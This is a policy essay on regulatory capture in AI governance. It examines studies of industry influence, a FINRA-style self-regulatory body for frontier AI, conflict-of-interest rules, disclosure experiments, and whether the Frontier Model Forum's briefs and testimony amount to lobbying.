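In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for capture in the news. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, then counted 249 instances in 100 articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection the researchers had built up while discussing the subject. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025, sampled from 181 relevant articles that the team had selected from more than 24,000 search results.

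Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection and 3% of the Reuters stories. The "revolving door", in which people move between government and the companies it regulates, appeared in 24% and 5%. The researchers found no capture in 11 of the Reuters articles. Their own collection was very unlikely to include such articles, because they had chosen its contents for being about capture. The total of 249 therefore depends heavily on which articles were included.

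It also depends on who reads the articles. Two members of the team labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and none of the same for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final labels, which is a normal way to handle difficult material. Still, the mechanisms are hard to recognise if two people who helped to develop the list often disagree about which ones an article shows.

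An instance in this count also doesn't mean that a rule was captured. The list includes "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", and a company can do both without changing a law. Another entry, "standard setting in consortia", covers consortia that develop and dictate practices without other relevant stakeholders. It partly fits the Frontier Model Forum, which develops practices but can't dictate them and has consulted some outsiders. None of the ten most common mechanisms came from the category that contains this entry, but that is only weak evidence in the Forum's favour, since Reuters rarely covers the publication of a taxonomy.

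Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or identify its causes, but they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. They also cite other examples, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which industry helped to draft. The emergency may be real, but their count can't establish that. Their list of mechanisms is more useful because it gives other researchers something to look for.

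### Safety research as an argument against regulation

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) uses examples rather than measurements to argue that safety work can help companies avoid or change laws. It borrows the distinction between avoiding a law and changing it from the legal scholar Tim Wu. Encryption, for example, can help a company avoid privacy law by making the data it holds no longer count as personal. Safety evaluations, the paper argues, can help companies change a law, or prevent one, by directing attention towards voluntary commitments.

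According to this argument, companies present evaluations as rigorous when a voluntary framework relies on them to trigger extra safeguards, but call the science of evaluation "nascent" when a legislature proposes binding rules. In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California safety bill, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that this immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had advised the US government in 2023 to help evaluation practices mature. More research makes the tests look more credible, which strengthens the case for relying on voluntary commitments, but because research is never finished, it can always seem too early for a law.

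Yew and Judge list the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum manages, among the funders of this research. The Forum's July 2024 brief on evaluations also fits the pattern, since the Forum admits there that the science is immature and gives only voluntary advice.

Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or that the companies describe them falsely. This is sensible, because AI evaluation was immature in 2024, and many people with no commercial interest would have said so. The companies' reasoning is weak where it moves from this immaturity to policy. If nobody can measure a danger reliably, regulators could wait before writing detailed rules, or they could demand more caution until the measurements improve, for example by requiring independent tests or a delay before release. A brief that acknowledges uncertainty and then discusses only voluntary practices implicitly favors waiting,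 and readers may not notice that there was a choice.

Yew and Judge's argument would be more convincing if they specified what evidence would count against it. Such evidence might be a developer stating in advance how good tests must be before a law can rely on them, and then supporting such a law once the tests meet that standard. Without a criterion of this kind, their examples fit their account, but they also fit a company that sincerely believes a law would be premature.

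### Two opposite accusations

Some people who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture say the leading developers want heavy rules to keep rivals out, while others say these developers want weak rules to keep their own costs down.

The accusation about heavy rules follows Stigler's theory, and Wei and colleagues note that most commentators on AI use "regulatory capture" in this sense. The accusation is common among investors and companies that release open models. Examples in the paper include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some of these complaints, which seem to serve the critics' own interests. Aidan Gomez made the same kind of accusation when he said the leading labs were forming a "cartel".

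The accusation can still be correct when the people making it are self-interested, and some academics make it too. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the dominant firms, partly because lawmakers lack expertise and turn to those firms for it. He would rely instead on general law, such as the rules on fraud, contracts and compensation for harm. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder position that even regulation with some benefits can favour large firms, because they can spread the cost of compliance more easily. For example, drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large firms can afford this far better than small ones. The US banking reforms of 2010 also led many smaller banks to close or sell up.

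Stigler's own data suggest that large firms don't always win these contests. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import the equivalent of 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. He thought small firms had more influence in politics than in the market, because they have votes and sympathy as well as money.

The accusation about weak rules comes mostly from academics and civil society. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that the US government let itself be "led by industry-centered expertise", while much of the industry opposed even the narrow requirements of SB 1047. Yew and Judge share this concern, as do Birhane and colleagues, and so did most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. Only three of the interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One, an economist, thought regulatory barriers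 hardly mattered when a single training run cost a billion dollars. Another said developers hadn't yet found a way to make money from their products and so had no market to defend, a reason that no longer holds.

A former congressional staffer described a strategy that combines the two. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. The Forum's briefs could serve this purpose well, because they are often meant to document what its members already do. If a legislature made the July 2024 brief compulsory, the members would probably change very little. A new developer would have to hire specialists in biological weapons and build a testing programme, although this would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

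On the whole, the Forum's publications fit the accusation about weak rules better than the one about heavy rules. Its recommendations on incident reporting, for example, would lighten the duties of every developer, including the members' rivals. The accusation about heavy rules applies better to the planned Standards Authority, which would have power over auditors, although its planners meant to spare Meta and most open-model developers at first.

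A critic cannot treat a company's support for a rule as proof that it wants to exclude rivals and also treat opposition to the same rule as proof that it wants to escape scrutiny, because then no company could ever show its innocence. Critics can avoid this problem by saying beforehand what a good rule would look like.

### What it would take to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, who studies economic policy, set a demanding standard for proving capture in a book they edited in 2013. By their definition, capture happens when an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A rule that matches what an industry wanted doesn't prove capture. For example, a rule requiring strong security would please developers and almost everyone else, because they all want to stop thieves from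 stealing models.

A researcher who wants to prove capture therefore has to show three things:

1. What the rule would have been if it had served the public interest, stated clearly enough for other people to dispute.
2. That the actual rule differs from this in the industry's favour.
3. That the industry intended the difference and did something that plausibly caused it.

Stigler's best-known evidence would probably not pass that test. By the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks, which competed with the railways. Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railways carried goods over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were better. For four-wheeled trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. The pattern fits a contest between interest groups, but the looser limits on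 better roads fit the public interest equally well, because heavy trucks damage bad roads. The limits in Texas and Louisiana are stronger evidence of capture, because they differed in a way that road damage doesn't explain. A truck that served only one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, but one that served two or more, and so competed with the railway, could carry only 7,000.

In AI, the first requirement is already hard to meet. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for regulating general-purpose AI. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but people who agree on that goal can still disagree about how much innovation to give up for it. Wei and colleagues adapt their definition of capture partly from Carpenter's. It has two elements, a harmful outcome and industry influence, but they decline to settle which outcomes would count.

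The requirement of intent is a particular problem for cultural capture, because an industry can shape how officials think without planning to. Some scholars would drop the requirement. Birhane and colleagues quote a looser definition, under which capture occurs when agencies consistently adopt policies that the regulated companies favour. That definition makes capture much easier to find, but an agency that kept taking good advice from industry would also count as captured.

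Suppose a state legislature copied the Forum's recommendation on near misses and made most reporting voluntary. To prove regulatory capture, a critic would first have to show that compulsory reporting would have served the public better, perhaps by finding serious warnings that companies had not disclosed. Earlier drafts of the bill might show that legislators had planned to require reports and changed their minds. The critic would then need emails, meeting records or testimony to link that change to the Forum's paper and show that the Forum's members had wanted a lighter reporting duty. The case would be much weaker if legislators had also heard from independent safety experts who preferred voluntary reporting.

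Nobody has assembled a case like this against a Forum brief. Wei and colleagues identify likely channels of influence, and Yew and Judge suggest how companies benefit from them, but neither study traces a particular rule back to industry guidance and shows that the public was worse off as a result. This is partly because agenda-setting is hard to document. Its main effect is to keep some options from being discussed, and those options leave few drafts or emails behind. A researcher could look instead for proposals that were common among independent experts but missing from official consultations after a brief came out.

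Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, in which the industry has skewed the rules in its favor but they still do more good than harm. Proof that a brief had softened one clause of a law would probably show only weak capture, and would be a reason to fix the clause rather than repeal the law.

They think people have often exaggerated past claims of capture, because many agencies have decent defences against it. Courts review agencies' decisions, the public can comment on proposed rules, and journalists investigate. But most of these defences protect formal rules. Nobody can ask a court to strike down an issue brief, and the Forum has no legal duty to invite comments or answer them. If a brief influences officials before they publish a proposal, they will have made some of the important choices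 before the formal safeguards apply.

Officials do not need proof of capture to take precautions against it. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in a company has to step aside from its case, even without proof that the shares would affect the verdict.

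## The case for industry drafting under public supervision

Under the third view of industry guidance, AI developers can supply test results and propose wording, but a public body makes the decision. A court can replace a judge who steps aside with another who knows the law just as well, but a government that excluded developers would lose the people who know the most about the models.

Industry drafting under public supervision already happens on a small scale. In early 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, asked for comments as it developed voluntary guidelines on the security of AI agents. In March the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) offered the expertise of the Forum's member firms. Three months later the Forum published its own brief on the same subject, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The Forum drew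 on its members for both documents, but CAISI was free to disregard their advice in the first.

CAISI's guidelines are voluntary, so many supporters of this view propose a stronger arrangement, in which a government agency supervises a self-regulatory organisation and can overrule it.

### How FINRA works

The usual model is FINRA (the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority), which regulates brokers and answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas (2026) explains the arrangement and proposes copying it for AI in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, an April article on the legal site Lawfare.

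Brokerage firms have to join FINRA to trade securities, and more than 3,000 have done so. FINRA writes rules on matters such as ethical conduct, record-keeping and customer protection. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it while the public comments. A complete rewrite of a rule needs public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months.

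FINRA also inspects its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or permanently bar it from the business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

The SEC requires most of FINRA's board to be independent of the industry. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) counts 12 public governors and 10 from industry. But the board's chairman, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial, and he defended self-regulation at FINRA's annual conference in May (FINRA, 2026).

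FINRA and its predecessor have had some serious failures. In 1994 researchers noticed that Nasdaq dealers avoided pricing many shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept trading costs high for investors. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats reserved for the public. Bernie Madoff's fraud later led FINRA to create an office for whistleblowers. Critics also say that FINRA is secretive, that it has an interest in the fines it collects and that the people it investigates lack some of the protections they would have against a government agency. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) acknowledges that the newspaper published a case for abolishing such bodies a year earlier, but argues that one might suit AI.

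According to Thomas, the SEC has repeatedly compared self-regulation with the alternatives and concluded that the system's expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. This is useful evidence, though the SEC helps to run the system it was judging. The Madoff case isn't clear evidence for direct regulation, because the SEC also missed the fraud.

### Applying the model to AI

Thomas calls the Frontier Model Forum a "proto-SRO", an early form of self-regulatory organisation. He notes that every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it, but says it lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

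| Feature | FINRA | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Voluntary, for firms that apply and meet its criteria |
| Rules | Binding on members, subject to SEC review | None; its briefs only recommend |
| Discipline | Fines, suspensions and permanent bars | No published power to punish members |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry governors | Representatives of member firms only |
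| Annual budget | About $1.3 billion | $3 million in revenue in fiscal 2025 |

Under Thomas's April plan, Congress would create a supervising agency, require every large developer to join the Forum and let the Forum write binding rules. In his example, a developer whose model scores above a set threshold on the Forum's test for biological risk would have to submit further test results before release. If the developer released the model without them, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could go to court.

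Compulsory membership would ease the competitive problem left by a voluntary minimum, because a developer's American rivals would have to run the same tests. The law could also exempt this cooperation from antitrust rules. The planned Standards Authority would have neither legally required membership nor a government supervisor.

The idea gained support quickly. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the administration was considering such a body, shortly after Hassabis published his proposal. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Dave McCormick among the idea's supporters and described it as a middle option between free markets and direct control.

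By then Thomas had changed several parts of his design, mostly in ways that would make capture harder. In April he had proposed giving each member firm a seat on the board. In July he proposed that members elect a smaller number of industry governors, with independent governors outnumbering them by two or three. He had also planned to fund the body through fees on AI developers, but now preferred to charge companies that supply computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold its money.

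Thomas would have the supervisor, rather than the industry, decide which firms count as frontier developers, because established firms could otherwise set the definition to suit themselves. He would start with any firm that maintains a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and later replace this threshold with a test of what models can do.

Funding would be a challenge even with rich members. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so the Forum's entire revenue for fiscal 2025 would pay for three engineers for a year.

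### Whether the supervisor can do its job

An industry body that writes the first draft has an advantage even when someone else has to approve it. It chooses which problems to deal with, and it may do only the minimum that the law requires. Thomas examines how two existing supervisors handle this. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the body that writes reliability standards for the electricity grid to propose one on a given subject, but it can't penalise an inadequate response. The SEC can rewrite the rules of the bodies it oversees. Thomas would let the AI supervisor set a deadline for a proposal and write the rule itself if the response was poor.

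Industry drafting under public supervision seems like the right design, but it only works if the supervisor has enough expertise to write a competent rule itself. The government therefore needs more expertise under this design than it first appears.

Supervision may also be slow, a point the Cato Institute (2026) makes using the history of securities regulation. In 1934 Congress left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, as chairman of the SEC, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door and hoping never to use it. Self-regulation had gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change the exchanges' rules.

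The US Constitution limits how far Congress can hand coercive power to private bodies, so the government has to keep the final say. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that blocked a model's release would face similar objections, since the order could cost a developer billions of dollars. Strong supervision would hold the private body accountable for its use of public power, but it would also bring back the approvals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

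Thomas's own articles reflect this tension. In April he wanted minor updates, such as changes to a test, to take effect immediately. But in July he wrote that the supervisor must approve every new rule, because the Constitution doesn't allow rules to take effect without government approval. Minor updates might therefore have to wait for approval too.

A Cato Institute article proposes dividing the work. Several private bodies would develop tests, each under an agency that already knows the subject, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biology. Federal agencies would still decide whether to punish a developer or block a release, or would at least review those decisions promptly. The article acknowledges that developers might choose the most lenient body, and suggests a common federal minimum in response. Dividing the work by function is sensible in any case, because a new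 way of phrasing test prompts doesn't need months of review and an order to withdraw a product probably does.

Speed would help little if the industry had also captured the supervisor. Thomas accepts that any supervisor will follow the party in power, because presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He would build the supervisor out of CAISI and leave it in the Commerce Department, which he says traditionally promotes industry. He relies on the self-regulatory body's board for independence, because the president couldn't dismiss its members.

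But Thomas also wants independent governors whom the industry respects, so he would require a majority of the industry governors, as well as the existing independent governors, to approve each new one. The companies could therefore keep out anyone they considered too critical. The board could have a nominally independent majority but no member who regularly votes against the developers.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, share some of this concern. They warn of "composition drift", in which public members acquire interests that move the board away from public priorities. They also compare industry-funded evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt.

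Their solution is stricter than Thomas's. Industry could pay for shared testing tools, but only outside money could fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Public-interest institutions would run the tests, and developers would have to commit to several years of funding and access to their models, including unreleased ones. Developers would contribute knowledge and equipment but wouldn't control the first draft. The plan would be harder to fund, and the outside experts would still need the companies' help to understand the models.

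### Procedures for people with conflicts

Congress may never create an AI regulator of this kind. Standards bodies and medical panels manage conflicts of interest without one, through rules about who takes part and how they reach decisions.

In the US, the American National Standards Institute accredits organisations that write voluntary standards. ANSI (2025) sets these requirements, among others:

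- **Openness.** Anyone with a direct and material interest can take part. The right to vote can't depend on membership of an organisation, and fees can't be an undue barrier.
- **Balance.** No single interest group should dominate. For safety standards, the traditional test is that none makes up more than a third of the voting committee.
- **Public comment.** The organisation announces its drafts and tries to resolve objections. It has to tell each objector in writing what it did about the objection and why.
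- **Appeal.** People whom a procedural decision has harmed can challenge it.

The one-third limit can stop AI developers from passing or blocking a standard on their own. Suppose a committee of 12 has four members from AI developers, everyone votes, and a standard needs two-thirds approval, which ANSI gives as an example of a suitable rule. The developers would need four outside votes to pass a standard and one to block it. On a Frontier Model Forum committee made up only of member firms, developers would have all the votes.

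ANSI's safeguards are weaker than they look. ANSI doesn't require a test for dominance unless an interested party complains in writing, and an unbalanced committee may only have to try to recruit more widely. LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process*, which describes how the Laser Institute of America writes laser safety standards, explains that ANSI approves the process and not the content. Appeals to ANSI are also limited to procedure, so a committee could follow every rule and still produce a bad standard.

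The rules vary between organisations too. *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* (Contreras, 2019) points out that terms such as "balance" have no generally accepted definition. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces the requirements to several sources, including antitrust, trade and procurement law. Those laws are largely about treating competitors and suppliers fairly, which is worthwhile but doesn't ensure that a safety test works.

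ANSI balances people with competing interests, while the Institute of Medicine's 2011 report *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* recommends keeping people with conflicts of interest off medical guideline panels where possible. Candidates should declare their interests before the panel is chosen. Some panels can't work without specialists who earn money from the treatments under discussion, but the report says these specialists should be a minority and shouldn't chair the panel. Funders should have no role in developing the guideline.

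The last rule would bar the Forum's members from writing the briefs they fund, though they could still give evidence to an independent panel. Applying the rule strictly would be difficult in AI because a large share of the experts work for developers, but universities and the UK's AI Security Institute have enough qualified people for a small panel.

### Does it help to disclose a conflict?

Disclosing conflicts of interest is easier than keeping people who have them off a panel, and the Forum already states on its website that its members fund it. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make advice worse.

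Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. The researchers recruited 147 students and asked some of them, the estimators, to guess the value of the coins in six jars. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The others, the advisers, examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

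Estimators guessed how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average, and always earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate. The other two groups earned more when their estimator guessed too high, and in one of these groups a prominent note told the estimator so.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
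|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4.00, although their private estimates hardly changed. Estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, an increase that wasn't statistically significant. Their errors grew significantly, and their earnings fell, though the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052).

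The researchers suggest that the advisers may exaggerate because they expect the reader to discount what they say, and that they may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

The coin jars were an awkward test because students tended to underestimate their value, so inflated advice could bring a guess closer to the truth by accident. The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses missed by more. A second experiment with 261 people used house prices, which participants judged better. Each adviser stayed with the same estimator for four rounds and copied out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it, while advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. This time, estimators discounted the conflicted advice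 significantly.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported further studies in which disclosing conflicts of interest backfired. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy returned to the coin-jar experiment but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

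Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that laboratory experiments disagree, and that feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduce the harm in some of them. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. This criticism is reasonable, though Cain also led the original study and isn't a neutral judge of it.

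The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI guidance, because nobody pays the Forum's staff according to an official's guess, and officials can ask other experts. But discounting is still difficult, because an official who knows that developers funded a paper on near misses doesn't know which recommendations to adjust, or by how much.

### A checklist for the Forum's briefs

To judge a brief, readers need a warning about who paid for it and ways to check its advice. Five things would help, and the Forum's June 2026 brief on agent security provides few of them.

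1. **Named authors.** The brief names none, so readers can't tell which companies' employees wrote it or what they know about the subject.
2. **Funding.** The brief has no funding statement. Readers have to look for one elsewhere on the Forum's website.
3. **Outside reviewers.** The Forum says it drew on discussions with security experts among its members and in the wider field. It doesn't name them or say whether any outsider reviewed the draft.
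4. **Recorded dissent.** The Forum discusses trade-offs and unanswered questions. For example, it asks whether approval requests that users click through create only an illusion of oversight. It doesn't report whether the experts disagreed about any of its advice.
5. **Answers to comments.** The brief includes no comments from outsiders and no replies to them.

The brief does better on references. At least 11 of its 30 footnotes cite material published by a member firm, but others cite government agencies and independent researchers, and readers can look them up. The Forum also qualifies its praise for a member's work. It describes a protocol Anthropic created for connecting agents to outside tools, then warns that the protocol's security depends on how carefully people implement it.

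The main text of the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) has the same gaps, and one passage shows why dissent matters. The Forum writes that frontier developers "are not positioned to monitor the broader ecosystem of biological tools". It wants them to watch how their own agents use such tools, and points to safeguards elsewhere, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. This division of labour may be fair, but it also limits what the Forum's members have to do. The Forum consulted outside biosecurity experts, and readers would benefit from knowing whether they agreed.

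Some experts may speak more freely if nobody publishes their names, especially about biological weapons. The Institute of Medicine allowed for this by keeping each review's authorship confidential unless the reviewer agreed otherwise. It still asked panels to explain differences of opinion and keep a written record of how they responded to reviewers. The Forum could do the same through the advisory board it once said would include academics and civil society.

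## Whether publishing guidance differs from lobbying

The Frontier Model Forum states on its funding web page that it "does not engage in lobbying". An official who believes this may read one of the Forum's briefs less warily than a letter from a company's lobbyist. Whether the statement is true depends on the definition of lobbying.

When the founders announced the Forum, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described it as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, told him that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking could count. The Forum lobbies by that everyday standard, because its May 2026 paper on incidents advises governments on how to write reporting rules, but legal definitions of lobbying are narrower.

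### Legal definitions

The main US lobbying law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, defines a lobbying contact as a spoken or written communication to certain federal officials, on a client's behalf, about matters such as legislation, regulations and government policy. These officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, White House staff, the most senior executive branch officials and people in policy-making posts. A career scientist who writes testing guidelines at CAISI would usually not be one of these officials, so a company could discuss the guidelines with the scientist in private without making a lobbying contact.

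The Act also lists 19 exceptions. Four of them cover most of what the Forum does in public:

- articles, speeches and other material available to the public
- testimony to a congressional committee
- replies to a request for comments in the Federal Register, the government's official journal
- written comments in a public proceeding.

Congress passed the Lobbying Disclosure Act to raise public awareness of "the efforts of paid lobbyists". The Act exempts published documents because anyone can already read them, not because they have no influence. A published brief can therefore change an official's mind without meeting the legal definition of lobbying.

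The Act also sets a threshold for individuals. An employee becomes a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months. Someone who works 520 hours in a quarter could spend about 100 hours lobbying and stay below the threshold. Even so, the Act is broader than the law it replaced. The U.S. House of Representatives' report on the bill cited a 1991 investigation, which found that almost 10,000 of the 13,500 people and organisations in a directory of Washington representatives had not registered as lobbyists.

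The Forum's statement is stricter than the Act in one respect, because the Forum says it doesn't lobby at all, rather than that it stays below the Act's threshold. But the Forum doesn't define "lobby".

The Act could apply to a brief because its definition of lobbying activities includes research "intended, at the time it is performed, for use in contacts", as well as coordination with other people's lobbying. If the Forum wrote a paper on incident reporting for general readers, that would be ordinary publishing, but the research could count as lobbying activity if the Forum wrote the same paper for a member's lobbyist to take to a Senate office. Outsiders can seldom tell which purpose a paper was written for, because lobbyists have to report the subjects they raised and the institutions they contacted, but not the documents they used.

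The Act also exempts FINRA's discussions with the SEC about FINRA's regulatory duties. The exemption covers only self-regulatory organisations in securities and commodities, so it would not apply to the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

US tax law defines lobbying separately. Companies can usually deduct their dues to a 501(c)(6) organisation, except for the share the organisation spends on lobbying. The tax definition has no general exception for testimony, although a communication normally counts as lobbying only if it reflects a view on specific legislation.

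A body that never lobbies therefore keeps its members' dues fully deductible, but the saving is probably too small to explain the Forum's policy. If each firm pays the $500,000 that the Forum's accounts suggest, it saves at most $105,000 a year at the 21% federal tax rate. Credibility is a likelier reason. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to Congress, Meserole (2026) said he had joined the Forum because he believed the public would need "trusted and credible channels" for information from industry.

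The European Union's approach is broader, as its Transparency Register covers activities that aim to influence EU policy or legislation even if nobody contacts an official directly. The 2021 agreement behind the register lists position papers, research and replies to consultations among the activities it can cover. It exempts answers to an EU institution's direct and specific request for facts or expertise.

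The EU classifies a publication by its aim, so a brief that only defined red teaming would probably fall outside the register, while one that recommended reporting rules to European lawmakers would be much harder to exclude. The same organisation could truthfully say in Washington that its publications weren't lobbying and still have to declare similar work in Brussels.

### The Forum's comments and testimony

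The Frontier Model Forum lists five public comments and one appearance before Congress.

| Date | Subject | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models | NIST |
| December 2024 | Safety of AI models for chemistry and biology | US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor |
| March 2025 | The national AI Action Plan | White House |
| September 2025 | Outline of a draft standard for testing and evaluating AI | NIST |
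| March 2026 | Security of AI agents | CAISI |
| June 2026 | AI and cybersecurity (testimony) | House Homeland Security subcommittee |

Officials had invited comments on all five subjects, and the Act's exceptions cover such replies. Most of the comments dealt with voluntary technical guidance. The comment on the Action Plan is the closest to ordinary lobbying, because the White House asked for advice on national policy. A private letter to White House staff on the same subject could have counted as a lobbying contact.

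The Forum also has contact with government outside its published documents. It was a founding member of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium in February 2024, which gave it a way to work with officials without writing to them formally.

The testimony is the best test of the Forum's claim because Meserole addressed it directly. He told the subcommittee on June 4 that he would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures" and aim to inform the debate instead. In a footnote, he added that the Forum has a policy against lobbying.

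Much of the testimony is informative. Meserole explains that frontier models can now find unknown software vulnerabilities on their own, and argues that this followed a long trend. In early 2025, for instance, researchers forecast that the best score on a software engineering test would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80% at the start of that year, and Anthropic's Mythos later scored 93%.

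Meserole also recommends that policymakers strengthen the existing channels for sharing information about AI threats "rather than creating entirely new channels". He asks for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share, and on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government. He says that efforts to secure critical infrastructure will fail unless the government and industry deal with adversarial distillation, the unauthorised copying of a model through its outputs.

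Meserole kept his promise in a narrow sense, since he did not endorse or oppose a bill. But a legislator considering a compulsory reporting system would have understood fairly clearly that he preferred existing channels, including voluntary arrangements between developers and CAISI and the Forum's own information-sharing agreement. His reasons are respectable, because people do share information more readily with organisations they already trust. They also support an arrangement that suits his members and keeps the Forum at the centre.

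Half of the testimony's 28 footnotes cite material from the Forum or its members. One cites the Forum's brief on the security of AI agents, which came out the day before the hearing. This is a normal way to prepare for a hearing, but the brief's timing shows how quickly a public paper can become evidence for legislators.

*House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Sandra Joyce of Google Threat Intelligence as a witness alongside Meserole, so the subcommittee heard from Google both directly and through the consortium it belongs to. Witnesses who avoid advocacy can't control how politicians use their appearance. The next day, the House Homeland Security Committee summarised the hearing in *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). The full title refers to leadership in "developing, deploying"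 frontier models, a goal that Meserole's written testimony hardly discusses.

### The member companies' own lobbying

The Forum can more easily stay out of lobbying because its members employ their own lobbyists. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* cites the Financial Times's lobbying figures, which come from public disclosures for the first half of 2026.

| Member company | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | Change |
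|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

The four companies spent about $17 million on lobbying in six months, nearly six times the Forum's revenue for all of fiscal 2025. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

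Lobbying spending continued to grow after the summer. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. That total includes Nvidia, which doesn't belong to the Forum.

Election spending is larger still, and lobbying disclosures don't include it. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups connected with the industry before the 2026 midterm elections. The donors included OpenAI and Anthropic, but also investors with no connection to the Forum.

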